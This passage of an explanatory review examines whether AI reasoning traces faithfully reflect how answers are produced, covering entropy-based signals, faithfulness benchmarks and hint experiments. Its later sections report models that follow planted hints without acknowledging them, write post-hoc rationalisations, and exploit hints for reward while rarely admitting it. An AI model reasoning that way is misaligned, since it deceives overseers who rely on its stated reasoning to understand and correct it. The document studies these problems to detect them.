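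One of their examples is harder to explain as recall. They asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking whether the film *Taal* came out later than *Puratchikkaaran*, and it answered "yes" in all 25 responses. It also answered "yes" to the reverse question in 23 of 25. It always dated *Taal* to 1999, but placed *Puratchikkaaran* before it for the first question and after it for the second. When they asked directly for the date of *Puratchikkaaran*, with thinking on, the five answers ranged from 1987 to 2013. Guessing a date afresh each time would not have supported a "yes" in 48 of 50 responses. The invented date may still have led to the answer, much as the copied "= 32" did in the triangle example, but the wording of the question probably shaped that date, which the trace presents as a remembered fact.

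## Answer entropy measured step by step along one trace

A user who can cut a trace short and have the model finish it can check whether the answer had already settled by that point. If it had, the rest of the original trace may only justify that answer.

### Early answering

Lanham and colleagues proposed a simple version of this check, the early-answering test. They collected 100 traces for each question in eight multiple-choice tasks, using a model with 175 billion parameters. They asked the model for its answer with no trace, then with the trace cut off after each successive sentence, and counted how often these early answers matched the one it gave after the full trace.

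The summary score, the area over the curve, is roughly the share of early answers that differ from the final one, averaged over the length of the trace. It ranged from 0.02 on easy school science questions to 0.44 on algebra word problems. The trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time on the three tasks with the lowest scores, and more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems.

Lanham and colleagues treat a low score as a sign of post-hoc reasoning, which they warn is not the same as unfaithful reasoning. They claim only that reasoning has fewer ways to be unfaithful if it isn't post-hoc.

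The score also depends heavily on difficulty. The model answered 96% of the easy science questions correctly with or without a trace, so the trace could hardly have changed many answers. In a separate test on addition, the answer changed less often when the sums were easier or the model was larger.

### A five-step trajectory

To measure prefix answer entropy, a user cuts the trace after step k, samples several continuations and calculates H_k, the entropy of their final answers. Early answering shows whether the answer has changed, while prefix answer entropy also shows how much the answer still varies at each cut.

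Suppose the model that is unreliable on 17 × 4 writes the trace below for 17 × 24, and a user samples five continuations after each step.

| Step | Text | Answers from five continuations | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Split 24 into 20 and 4. | 408 three times, 398, 418 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 17 × 20 = 340 | 408 twice, 398 twice, 418 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 17 × 4 = 68 | 408 four times, 418 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 340 + 68 = 408 | 408 five times | 0 |
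| 5 | The answer is 408. | 408 five times | 0 |

Entropy falls by a total of 0.95 from the first cut to the last. It rises once, after step 2, so the trace has one violation. A trace with no violations is called monotone.

The rise in this example is due entirely to chance. Calculating 17 × 20 doesn't help the model work out 17 × 4, so its probabilities for the three answers are 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 both before and after step 2. With five samples at each cut, the second entropy estimate will be higher than the first 39% of the time. Unlike a trace that is certain from the start, which will have no violations, a trace that stays uncertain for many steps will therefore tend to accumulate them even if its uncertainty never grows.

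### Whether entropy ever rises

Zhao proposed monotonicity as a cheap way to predict whether an answer is correct. The test used one trace per problem from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with five continuations of up to 150 tokens after each step. A trace counted as monotone if

H_{k+1} ≤ H_k + 0.01 for every k

On all 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, a grade-school maths set, monotone traces were right 93.2% of the time and the others 81.7%, a gap of 11.5 percentage points. On MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems, the figures were 63.7% and 30.4%, a gap of 33.3 points. Accuracy also fell steadily as violations increased. On MATH-500 it was 43.4% with one violation, 24.2% with two and 9.7% with three or more.

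Zhao concludes that it matters whether entropy falls consistently, not how far it falls in total. The evidence that the total drop doesn't matter is thin. It comes from a pilot on 300 GSM8K problems, where the total drop had a rank correlation of −0.059 with correctness.

The pilot's accuracy also seems oddly low. The model was right on 63.0% of the 300 pilot problems but on about 89.5% of the full test set from which they were randomly sampled. Chance can't plausibly explain a 26-point difference, so something else about the set-up probably changed. The accuracy gap between monotone and other traces was also larger in the pilot, at 21.9 points, than in three more runs with different random seeds, which gave 8.3, 13.8 and 5.2.

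The method also isn't clearly more efficient than sampling whole traces. Zhao says it uses about 1,500 tokens per problem, while three full traces used 831 tokens in the pilot. Keeping the 73.7% of problems where those traces agreed most gave 70.6% accuracy, compared with 68.8% for the same share chosen by monotonicity. Zhao accepts that voting can do slightly better and presents monotonicity as a way to decide which answers should be checked again.

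### A preregistered reproduction

In *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, Cochran (2026) repeated the test with four models on both full test sets. Cochran registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before the main runs, which makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis afterwards. The first model in the table, which Cochran calls the anchor, is the one Zhao used. R1-Distill is a Qwen model trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1.

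| Model and dataset | Monotone traces | Accuracy gap (points) | Correlation of total drop with correctness | AUROC, monotone or not | AUROC, number of violations | AUROC, final entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 56.3% | 9.6 | −0.018 | 0.591 | 0.620 | 0.606 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 14.6% | 27.5 | 0.414 | 0.569 | 0.690 | 0.771 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 69.3% | 20.7 | 0.030 | 0.589 | 0.596 | 0.612 |
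| Mistral-7B, MATH-500 | 30.2% | 7.5 | 0.163 | 0.601 | 0.641 | 0.701 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 51.1% | 21.9 | 0.126 | 0.667 | 0.700 | 0.728 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 15.7% | 21.9 | 0.370 | 0.568 | 0.675 | 0.774 |
| R1-Distill-7B, GSM8K | 1.3% | 48.9 | 0.459 | 0.514 | 0.562 | 0.812 |
| R1-Distill-7B, MATH-500 | 0.6% | 10.0 | 0.379 | 0.502 | 0.599 | 0.786 |

The main finding held up. On the anchor model, the gaps were 9.6 and 27.5 points, close to the original 11.5 and 33.3. The gap was also clearly positive for the other two standard models. Accuracy was lower when there were more violations in all eight combinations of model and dataset.

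The correlation for the total drop depended on the setting. It was −0.018 for the anchor on GSM8K, which matches the pilot. It was 0.414 for the same model on MATH-500, so the size of the drop was quite informative there.

A likely reason is that the drop is small both when the model is certain throughout and when it is uncertain throughout. On easy problems, many traces start out certain and end up correct, so a small drop often goes with a correct answer. On harder problems, fewer traces start out certain, and the total drop mostly reflects how certain the model is at the end.

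The limit of 600 tokens per trace cut off 36% of the anchor's traces, so Cochran checked whether it could explain the MATH-500 result. Raising the limit to 1,280 tokens reduced the share cut off to 3.2%, and the correlation became, if anything, stronger, with a confidence interval from 0.423 to 0.568.

Monotonicity was almost useless for R1-Distill. Only 17 of its 1,319 GSM8K traces and three of its 500 MATH-500 traces were monotone, so the gaps in the last two rows mean little. Long traces have more cuts at which entropy can rise by chance. The token limit also stopped many traces before they reached an answer, which is why the model scored only 34% on GSM8K. Even with a limit of 4,096 tokens, 22% of its traces in a sample of 50 MATH-500 problems were unfinished. These results come from one small model under a tight limit, so other reasoning models could behave differently.

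Final entropy, measured at the last usable cut, had a higher AUROC for correctness than monotonicity in all eight combinations. That comparison is slightly unfair to monotonicity, because a yes-or-no flag leaves many pairs of traces tied. The number of violations is a fairer comparison, and final entropy had a higher AUROC than it did in seven of the eight. Final entropy therefore seems to have predicted correctness better than whether entropy fell at every step. On the different ranking measure that Zhao reported, final entropy scored higher than monotonicity in six or seven combinations, depending on how Zhao calculated it.

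Both studies also found that the size of the largest rise was only weakly related to correctness, as you would expect if many rises are sampling noise. Zhao's check on the 0.01 tolerance doesn't rule out noise. Raising the tolerance to 0.10 left the result unchanged, but Cochran points out that the arithmetic almost guaranteed this. With five usable answers, entropy can take only seven values, and the closest two are just over 0.10 apart.

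### Scoring an answer with its own samples

The strong result for final entropy has a problem because entropy and correctness were measured from the same five continuations. Cochran counted a trace as correct if the majority answer among the continuations from the last cut was correct. This links the two measures, apart from any link through the model's reliability.

Suppose a trace stops without a clear conclusion, and the model then answers 408, 398 or 418 with probabilities 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. If five sampled answers all agree, the majority answer is 408 in 99% of cases. If they split two, two and one, with ties broken at random, it is 408 in only 43% of cases. Low entropy among the samples predicts a correct label here even though the trace and the model's probabilities are the same every time.

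To measure the effect, Cochran reran 100 MATH-500 problems on the anchor model and scored the answer in the trace itself. The AUROC for final entropy fell from 0.772 to 0.698, while the AUROC for the number of violations stayed at 0.660 and the one for monotonicity at 0.541. Final entropy's lead over the number of violations shrank from 0.112 to 0.038, which is too small to be confident about with 100 problems. The correlation for the total drop fell only from 0.350 to 0.315, so shared samples probably aren't the main reason for that result.

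Final entropy also covers different amounts of text in different traces. If a trace has already given its answer, the model often adds nothing more, so the last usable cut comes before the answer. This happened in 65 of the 67 completed traces that Cochran examined and in none of the 33 that hit the token limit.

### Two readings of early certainty

Zhao and Cochran both tested whether entropy predicts correct answers, but neither labelled traces as faithful or unfaithful. The difference between correctness and faithfulness matters most when entropy is low from the start.

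Suppose one model is completely reliable at multiplication, and another copies 408 from a hint and writes the same working to justify it. After every step, all five continuations from each model give 408. Both entropy trajectories are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, and both count as monotone because the entropy never rises. An early fall to zero is therefore equally consistent with an easy question and with a model justifying an answer it has already settled on.

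The type of continuation affects what early certainty means. Zhao and Cochran let the model continue from the cut, so it could finish the multiplication before answering. Zero entropy after step 1 may therefore show only that the model reliably does the remaining work. Forced answering instead ends the trace at the cut and adds a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is". Some models resume the calculation anyway, and *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) excludes those responses.

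Forced answering can separate a model that needs to write out the working for 17 × 24 from one that copies the answer from a hint. Answer entropy should stay high until the working is on the page if the model needs it, and should be low from the start if the model copies the hint. However, entropy will also be low from the start if the model can work out 17 × 24 without writing anything.

*Think or Not?* (2025) gives some support to the view that early certainty mostly marks questions the model finds easy. It measured entropy over the possible answers at each step, using token probabilities after a prompt for the final answer. Before the reasoning model QwQ-32B had done any reasoning, entropy was already lower on questions it later got right than on those it got wrong, especially on benchmarks that rely on knowledge or common sense. This doesn't show that the traces were faithful, because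 a model that knows an answer can still invent a justification for it.

On ProntoQA, a benchmark with two possible answers to each question, entropy first rose and then fell. That rise would count against the trace in a monotonicity test, but it could be a sign of faithfulness, since the reasoning may have weakened an initial guess.

Early certainty also occurs on questions the model gets wrong. *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) examined errors by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images. In 33.8% of them, the wrong option led by the middle of the trace and stayed ahead. The model may have processed the question as an easy one, or the rest of the trace may have been a justification of a mistake.

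### When reasoning models settle on an answer

Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced three Qwen3 reasoning models to answer after every sentence of the trace. Qwen3-4B changed its answer during the trace in only 32% of queries, averaged over their datasets. It wrote another 760 tokens on average after the last change.

These figures depend partly on the mix of tasks, since the answer almost never changed when the model only had to choose a software tool. They also depend on what counts as a change. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, the forced answer briefly flipped and returned about three times per trace, so Datta and colleagues used a smoothing rule that accepts a new answer only after it has held for several steps. Their title goes further than the evidence, because a stable forced answer shows what the model would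 say if interrupted, and that answer might still have been open to change.

*Drop the Act* (2026) uses a looser definition, placing the commitment point at the first cut where the model gives the correct answer. A lucky guess can meet this definition. A model guessing independently at random among four options at each of five cuts would give the correct answer at least once 76% of the time. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* requires the answer to stay correct at every later cut, which removes most of these cases. *Drop the Act* also notes that a valid proof can contain a long restatement after the answer has settled, so text written after commitment isn't necessarily false or misleading.

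Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tried to exclude easy questions. They dropped every trace where the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, and kept only those that greatly increased the model's confidence. They then tracked the probability of the forced answer after each sentence, for three reasoning models on mathematics, logic and science questions.

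Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence. In gpt-oss-20b's traces, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The jump came after 13–23% of the tokens for a Gemma 4 model and after 43–68% for gpt-oss-20b. So even when a model needed some reasoning to reach its answer, it often wrote a lot more afterwards, including sentences that appeared to question or recheck that answer.

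*Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) found that agreement rose more gradually on puzzles with many valid solutions. It cut 24 traces per model at nine points and sampled 16 continuations from each point. The share of continuations that ended in the original solution typically reached 90% between 40% and 80% of the way through the trace, depending on the model and the type of puzzle. A model that restarts the work from an early cut could reach a different valid solution, so agreement on these puzzles is better evidence that the model had committed to a solution than agreement on the only correct answer to a sum.

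Scalena and colleagues call the text after the jump epiphenomenal, meaning it has little or no influence on the answer. They tested this by changing numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition mathematics. When they changed 20% of the numbers before the jump, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed numbers after it.

The comparison isn't quite even, because the first condition removed everything after the jump, while the second left all the earlier working intact. Changing half of the numbers after the jump left the answer unchanged in only 72% of runs, so the later text had some influence, at least when it contained enough errors.

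A trajectory can also be flat when the reasoning includes a genuine check. Suppose a model starts out favoring "prime" as the answer for 397, then divides 397 by every prime up to 19. Each division leaves a remainder, so the model answers "prime". It might well have changed its answer if one of the divisions had left no remainder. But forced answers would have been "prime" at every cut, so the divisions would seem to have contributed nothing.

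## How the signals score against human labels of unfaithful reasoning

Most of the experiments so far tested signals against whether the answer was correct. FaithCoT-Bench, from Shen and colleagues, allows a more direct test because people labelled its reasoning traces for faithfulness. Token probabilities do badly on it, and some of the better signals score well partly because they detect wrong answers.

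### How two experts labelled the traces

Shen and colleagues took 100 questions each from LogiQA (a logic exam), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and AQuA (algebra word problems), plus 78 biology questions from HLE, a very difficult exam. Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered them with reasoning traces.

Two experts labelled each of more than 1,000 traces independently. They then discussed the cases where they disagreed or felt unsure, checked each other's labels, and discarded any trace they still couldn't agree on. The usual measure of agreement between two sets of labels is Cohen's kappa:

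kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when the labels agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely. The experts' final kappa was between 0.81 and 0.97, depending on the domain. This is very high, but it measures agreement after discussion, so it doesn't show how easy the traces were to judge.

The annotators were instructed to judge whether the reasoning was consistent, transparent and causally connected to the answer, and to ignore whether the answer was correct. The signs of unfaithful reasoning they recorded most often were skipped steps (24%) and explanations that concentrated on the chosen option (20%).

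### Perplexity, answer tracing and information gain

Shen and colleagues tested eleven detection methods, three of which use token probabilities. They report these three only for Llama and Qwen, the two models with public weights. One of the three is perplexity, which measures how surprising the trace's own tokens are.

Answer tracing follows the probability of the final answer a as the trace grows. If c_1 to c_i is the trace so far, the change at position i is

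Δ_i = p(a | c_1 … c_i) − p(a | c_1 … c_{i−1})

The assumption is that faithful reasoning makes the answer steadily more probable. Suppose a model is unsure of the intermediate step 17 × 4, and the probability of the final answer, 408, after successive steps is 0.60, 0.60, 0.97 and 0.99. The changes are 0, 0.37 and 0.02. If the model were certain from the start, every change would be close to zero, and that result is as ambiguous here as it was for prefix answer entropy.

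Information gain compares the probabilities of the trace's tokens with and without the question Q:

IG = −Σ_i p(c_i | c_{<i}) log p(c_i | c_{<i}) + Σ_i p(c_i | c_{<i}, Q) log p(c_i | c_{<i}, Q)

Here c_{<i} is the part of the trace before token i. A high value is supposed to mean that the question influenced the reasoning. This is a weak test of faithfulness because a trace that rationalises a copied answer still uses the numbers in the question.

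The formula also includes only the token the model wrote, so its terms are not full entropies. The quantity −p log p is largest when p is about 0.37 and falls on either side. If the question makes a token eight times as likely, raising its probability from 0.05 to 0.40, that token's term rises from 0.15 to 0.37. The gain then falls by 0.22, which counts against the trace.

The table gives a selection of the main results as F1 scores on a scale from 0 to 100. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged traces that are unfaithful) and recall (the share of unfaithful traces that the method flags). Both judges are language models. The step judge looks for errors in individual steps of the trace, and the overall judge assesses whether the whole trace is faithful.

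| Model and questions | Random | Perplexity | Answer tracing | Information gain | Step judge | Overall judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, logic | 35.4 | 19.2 | 45.9 | 51.2 | 59.4 | 77.7 |
| Qwen, misconceptions | 34.8 | 5.7 | 45.5 | 57.8 | 59.6 | 76.1 |
| Llama, algebra | 37.4 | 36.1 | 30.8 | 20.2 | 70.3 | 67.8 |
| Llama, biology | 43.8 | 52.4 | 76.2 | 9.5 | 69.2 | 79.2 |
| Qwen, biology | 46.8 | 55.8 | 51.2 | 41.2 | 62.9 | 69.2 |

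Answer tracing's F1 of 76.2 on Llama's biology traces is misleadingly high. Its agreement with the human labels was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.05. The published F1, accuracy and kappa together imply that at least 71% of these traces were unfaithful, so flagging every trace would have given an F1 of at least 83.

In the other seven combinations of model and domain, answer tracing had a negative kappa, so it agreed with the experts less often than expected by chance. Information gain had kappas between −0.06 and 0.09. For the same two models, the overall judge had kappas of 0.46 to 0.67 on the logic and algebra questions.

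A later experiment used AUROC, which, unlike F1 and kappa, does not depend on the choice of a threshold. Lv, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Faithful Reasoning Processes with Spatio-Temporal Latent Dynamics for Large Language Models*, applied three token-probability measures (the probability of the most likely token, perplexity and entropy) to the logic and misconception traces from FaithCoT-Bench, using three models to calculate the probabilities. The measures' AUROCs were between 0.44 and 0.50.

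The same measures had AUROCs between 0.68 and 0.77 on ProcessBench, which labels errors in the steps of mathematical solutions. This is decent evidence that token probabilities are better at finding mistakes than at finding unfaithful reasoning, but the benchmarks also differ in subject matter. In addition, at least one of the three models, Qwen3-4B, wrote none of the FaithCoT-Bench traces, so its probabilities measure how predictable another model's reasoning was.

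### How much wrong answers explain

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, a re-analysis of FaithCoT-Bench, starts with a baseline for detectors that treats every wrong answer as unfaithful and every correct answer as faithful. The baseline isn't a usable detector because it requires the answer key, but it had an AUROC of 0.696 on 633 traces from Llama and Qwen. None of the algorithmic signals in the re-analysis scored higher.

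The baseline does well because unfaithful labels are more common on wrong answers. The size of this difference depends on the version of the data, since the counts in the benchmark paper differ from those in the release the researchers analysed.

| Label and answer | Benchmark paper | Analysed release |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful, correct | 605 | 682 |
| Unfaithful, correct | 185 | 107 |
| Faithful, wrong | 189 | 281 |
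| Unfaithful, wrong | 204 | 233 |
| Total | 1,183 | 1,303 |

Wrong answers account for 69% of the unfaithful traces in the release but 52% in the paper. When a wrong answer is used as a yes-or-no predictor of unfaithfulness, AUROC is the average of the share of unfaithful traces with wrong answers and the share of faithful traces with correct answers. AUROC is 0.70 for all four models in the release and 0.64 using the paper's counts. Wrong answers are linked to unfaithful labels in both versions, but the strength of the link is uncertain.

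The release's documentation also swapped the codes for correct and wrong answers, so anyone who relied on it would have attributed each result to the wrong group. The researchers worked out what the codes meant from the stored answers, and the benchmark's maintainers corrected the documentation in July 2026.

### Step removal and prefix instability

The re-analysis tests two more signals that use answer probabilities. The step-removal score measures how much the probability of the model's answer changes when someone deletes one step at a time. For a trace C with T steps, it is

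step-removal score = (1/T) Σ_i |P(a | C) − P(a | C without step i)|

If the steps produced the answer, deleting one should make a difference, so a high score is meant to indicate faithfulness.

Prefix instability measures how much the probabilities of all the possible answers change as the trace unfolds. If p_t(a) is the probability of answer a after the first t steps, then

prefix instability = (1/(T − 1)) Σ_{t=2}^{T} Σ_a |p_t(a) − p_{t−1}(a)|

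Suppose the probability of "yes" on a yes-or-no question is 0.50 after the first step, 0.60 after the second and 0.95 after the third. The probability of "no" falls by the same amounts, so the total changes are 0.20 and 0.70, and the instability is 0.45. The idea is again that reasoning which matters should change the answer's probability.

Used as intended, both signals did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.349 for step removal and 0.374 for prefix instability. Reversing them, so that a high score indicates unfaithfulness, gives 0.651 and 0.626. The researchers reversed them after comparing the scores with the labels, and a user without labels would have had no reason to do so.

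The next table gives the reversed scores for all 633 traces, then separately for those with wrong and correct answers. "Unsupported steps" is the number of steps that an entailment model did not classify as following from the question and earlier steps. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, rated each trace from 0 to 100 without the answer key.

| Signal | All traces | Wrong answers (270) | Correct answers (363) |
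|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 0.696 | – | – |
| Step removal, reversed | 0.651 | 0.530 | 0.667 |
| Prefix instability, reversed | 0.626 | 0.481 | 0.659 |
| Unsupported steps | 0.569 | 0.541 | 0.626 |
| Number of steps | 0.575 | 0.547 | 0.622 |
| Prompted judge | 0.771 | 0.635 | 0.832 |

### Why step removal runs backwards

The researchers' explanation is that a model that solved a problem can often solve it again with a step missing. Suppose a model can multiply 17 by 24. Deleting "17 × 4 = 68" from its trace might lower the probability of 408 only from 0.99 to 0.96, because the model can redo the product. Now suppose another model can't solve an algebra problem, so it guesses an answer and writes an argument for it. Deleting a step might lower the probability of that answer from 0.90 to 0.45. Because the second drop is larger, step removal would rate the rationalisation as more faithful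 than the calculation.

Among traces with correct answers, the average score was 0.230 for faithful traces and 0.405 for unfaithful ones. Among traces with wrong answers, it was 0.371 for faithful traces and 0.397 for unfaithful ones. Only the average for faithful traces with correct answers is well below the others, as one would expect if the score mainly reflected how easily the model could answer the question.

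The same results could also mean that some of the human labels are wrong. If a model would have given the same answer without a step, the answer may not have come from that step, however sensible it looks to a reader. Deleting the step can't settle this, because a model that did use it might also be able to redo it. The inversion therefore shows that step removal and the experts disagree, but not which is closer to what the model did. Step removal also gave inverted scores on traces where a hint had changed the answer, which suggests that errors by the experts don't fully explain the inversion, although the comparison traces there came from questions the model could already solve.

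### Honest errors and unfaithful errors

When the answer is correct, the task is to tell a real solution from a rationalisation. Reversed step removal, reversed prefix instability and the count of unsupported steps all did better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.67. The count of unsupported steps seems to work mostly because unfaithful traces were longer. In the full release, the share of unsupported steps had an AUROC of only 0.53. Length explains little of the other two results, which stayed at about 0.64 and 0.65 after adjustment for it.

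When the answer is wrong, none of the algorithmic signals was detectably better than chance at telling honest mistakes from unfaithful ones. The samples are too small to rule out a modest effect. For reversed step removal, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.462 to 0.598. It scored 0.136 higher on correct answers than on wrong ones, with an interval from 0.035 to 0.235, so it probably works better on correct answers, but the size of the difference is unclear.

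The judge did better than the algorithmic signals in both groups. On all 1,303 labelled traces from the four models, its AUROC was 0.782, compared with 0.703 for the answer key. The judge scored 0.830 on correct answers and 0.679 on wrong ones.

Even the pooled score of 0.679 somewhat overstates the judge's performance. Within a single model's wrong answers, the judge scored between 0.60 and 0.66. The pooled score is higher partly because models and domains differ both in how often they produce unfaithful traces and in the ratings the judge tends to give them. The judge's scores on wrong answers also varied widely by domain, with 0.880 on algebra and 0.604 on the misconception questions.

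These figures cast some doubt on the benchmark paper's suggestion that stronger models write more convincing rationalisations. Shen and colleagues found that their overall judge had F1 scores from 64.6 to 79.2 on traces from Llama and Qwen, but from 41.6 to 71.2 on traces from GPT-4o-mini and Gemini.

F1 also falls when unfaithful traces are rarer, even if the detector is just as good. A detector that catches 80% of unfaithful traces and wrongly flags 20% of faithful ones has an F1 of 76 when 40% of traces are unfaithful, and 55 when 15% are. AUROC doesn't depend on how common unfaithful traces are. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, the stronger models' traces were no harder to judge, at least on wrong answers. The judge's AUROC on those answers was 0.599 for Llama and 0.641 for Qwen, compared with 0.657 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.642 for Gemini.

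### What a test of answer entropy would have to beat

Neither study tests semantic entropy over resampled answers. All their probability measures start from a single trace, so the studies don't show whether reasoning is more likely to be unfaithful when the answer varies between full runs.

The label counts can help interpret such a test. In experiments by Farquhar and colleagues, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79 for detecting wrong answers. Suppose a signal had the same AUROC for wrong answers on FaithCoT-Bench but carried no further information about faithfulness. If each unfaithful trace in the release is paired with each faithful one, only the unfaithful trace has a wrong answer in 48.5% of pairs, and the signal would give it the higher score 79% of the time. In 9.2% of pairs, only the faithful trace has a wrong answer, and the unfaithful trace would get the higher score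 21% of the time. In the remaining pairs, both answers are correct or both are wrong, so the unfaithful trace would get the higher score half the time.

The overall AUROC would be 0.61. With a large enough sample, a researcher could report this as clear success at detecting unfaithful reasoning, even though the signal had detected only wrong answers. The signal would have to detect unfaithful reasoning separately among correct and wrong answers for the result to count as evidence about faithfulness.

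### How far to trust the labels

The correctness of the answers may have biased the labels. The experts saw each model's final answer and could probably often tell whether it was right. If a wrong answer made them more suspicious of the reasoning, this would inflate both the share of unfaithful traces with wrong answers and the 0.696 figure.

The re-analysis addresses this objection partly by repeating the tests with a different label. FaithCoT-Bench has a simple faithful-or-unfaithful label as well as a four-way code that includes correctness. The results were much the same with either, but this is a weak check because the two agree on 95.7% of traces and come from the same annotation project. Better evidence comes from a linear classifier that used Llama's activations to separate honest from unfaithful errors with an AUROC of 0.67, which would be surprising if the labels on wrong answers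 were just noise. The researchers found no significant effect of this kind for Qwen.

The experts also had only the text to judge from, and at least one of their labels is puzzling. One trace in the benchmark paper is for a question about what "coma" originally stood for. Its argument is that English took the word from the Greek for "deep sleep", so it didn't stand for any phrase. The answer is correct and the argument seems coherent, but the trace is labelled "unfaithful". The stated grounds are that earlier reasoning was overturned without explanation, though it's hard to see which reasoning that was.

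Shen and colleagues gave their overall judge definitions very close to those in the experts' instructions, including definitions of post-hoc rationalisation and unexplained jumps. The judge can therefore agree with the experts because both look for the same features in the text. High agreement means that a language model can apply the experts' criteria fairly well, but not that the judge or the experts have identified what produced the answer.

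The step-removal and prefix-instability results are also limited because they all come from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, small models from 2024 that write short traces. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens and recheck their work. Deleting one step might then change almost nothing, since the model may have stated the same result several times.

### What entropy adds to two white-box detectors

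Some newer detectors, such as GeoFaith, combine entropy with information from inside the model. Lv and colleagues developed GeoFaith mainly as a reward for training models. Part of its score comes from the model's activations at the end of the trace, and the other part from how entropy changes along the trace. After each chunk of reasoning, the researchers feed in the model's final answer and average the token entropy over that answer. They penalise entropy that stays flat, jumps sharply or moves up and down.

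GeoFaith had AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.60 on the logic traces from FaithCoT-Bench and between 0.66 and 0.80 on the misconception traces. The published ablation, which removes one part of the score at a time, looks encouraging for entropy:

| Model | Activations only | Entropy only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.713 | 0.609 | 0.756 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.698 | 0.674 | 0.729 |

Adding entropy to the activations raised the AUROC by 0.043 for Llama and 0.031 for Qwen. But the figures for the full method equal its average over four datasets. Two of those are the ProcessBench sets, which are labelled for errors in steps, and the whole gain could come from them.

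The penalty for flat entropy is also questionable as a test of faithfulness, because it applies to any model that is certain from the first step. In the re-analysis, among traces with correct answers, those with steadier answer probabilities were, if anything, more likely to be labeled faithful.

Lv and colleagues say they target observable faithfulness, which means that the reasoning is valid, grounded in evidence and consistent with the answer, not that it caused the answer. In one of their examples, the problem is to find the shortest distance from the curve xy = 8 to the origin. The trace correctly gives 16 as the smallest value of x² + y² but omits the square root, so it ends with 16 instead of 4. They count this trace as unfaithful, although its faulty reasoning could easily have produced the answer.

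Entropy has a smaller role in CIE-Scorer, a detector presented in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026). It traces which internal features contributed to selected tokens in each sentence. It then builds one graph from these internal computations and another from the model's representations of the written sentences, and measures unfaithfulness as the distance between the two. The researchers trained it on labelled traces.

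CIE-Scorer uses entropy only to help choose which tokens to trace. It first drops the tokens with the lowest entropy. It then replaces each remaining token and measures how much the rest of the sentence and the model's next predictions change. It chooses tokens mostly by the size of that change, with some extra weight for high entropy.

On Llama's FaithCoT-Bench traces, choosing tokens by both the replacement test and entropy gave an average F1 of 71.1 over the four domains, compared with 62.3 for the replacement test alone and 58.1 for entropy alone. Adding entropy to the replacement test raised F1 by 8.8 points on average, but most of this came from one domain, where the gain was 22.6 points. The gains in the other three were 2.1, 9.0 and 1.5 points. The paper's tables are inconsistent about whether the domain with the largest gain was algebra or biology.

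The paper reports that CIE-Scorer beats every method it was compared with, but the comparison leaves out the strongest judge in the original benchmark. That judge, which read only the text, had an F1 of 77.7 on Llama's logic traces, compared with 60.8 for CIE-Scorer, though the two may not have been tested on exactly the same traces.

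## Confident answers that the stated reasoning did not produce

Human annotators have to infer from the text whether a trace's reasoning produced its answer. Hint experiments avoid some of this guesswork because the researchers plant a possible cause and can compare the answers with and without it. A strong hint can make a model give the same answer every time, in which case answer entropy is zero and can't be used to detect the hint's influence.

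### From biased prompts to reasoning models

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They biased prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority figure, and found that the bias changed models' answers on hard reasoning tasks without appearing in their reasoning traces.

Chen and colleagues applied the idea to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time, according to the review in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Traces that did not acknowledge the hint tended to be longer than those that did. Models trained with reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

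Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models, with 498 multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and graduate-level science. Each hint pointed to a wrong answer. A case counted as influenced if the model gave the hinted answer with the hint and a different answer without it. This happened in 20% to 45% of hinted runs on average, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 judged how often each model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning, and the rates ranged from 39.7% of influenced cases for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

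DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, almost double its earlier figure, but this doesn't show that the model had improved. Young used more explicit hints and different judging criteria, and may have tested a different version of the model.

Someone who sees only the final response is less likely to learn that a hint influenced the answer. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final responses. In a similar set of 10,506 influenced cases, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) found that 55.4% acknowledged the hint only in the trace and 11.8% acknowledged it nowhere. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation for many of these cases is that final responses are short and leave out most of the reasoning.

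### Preferences hidden in emails and notes

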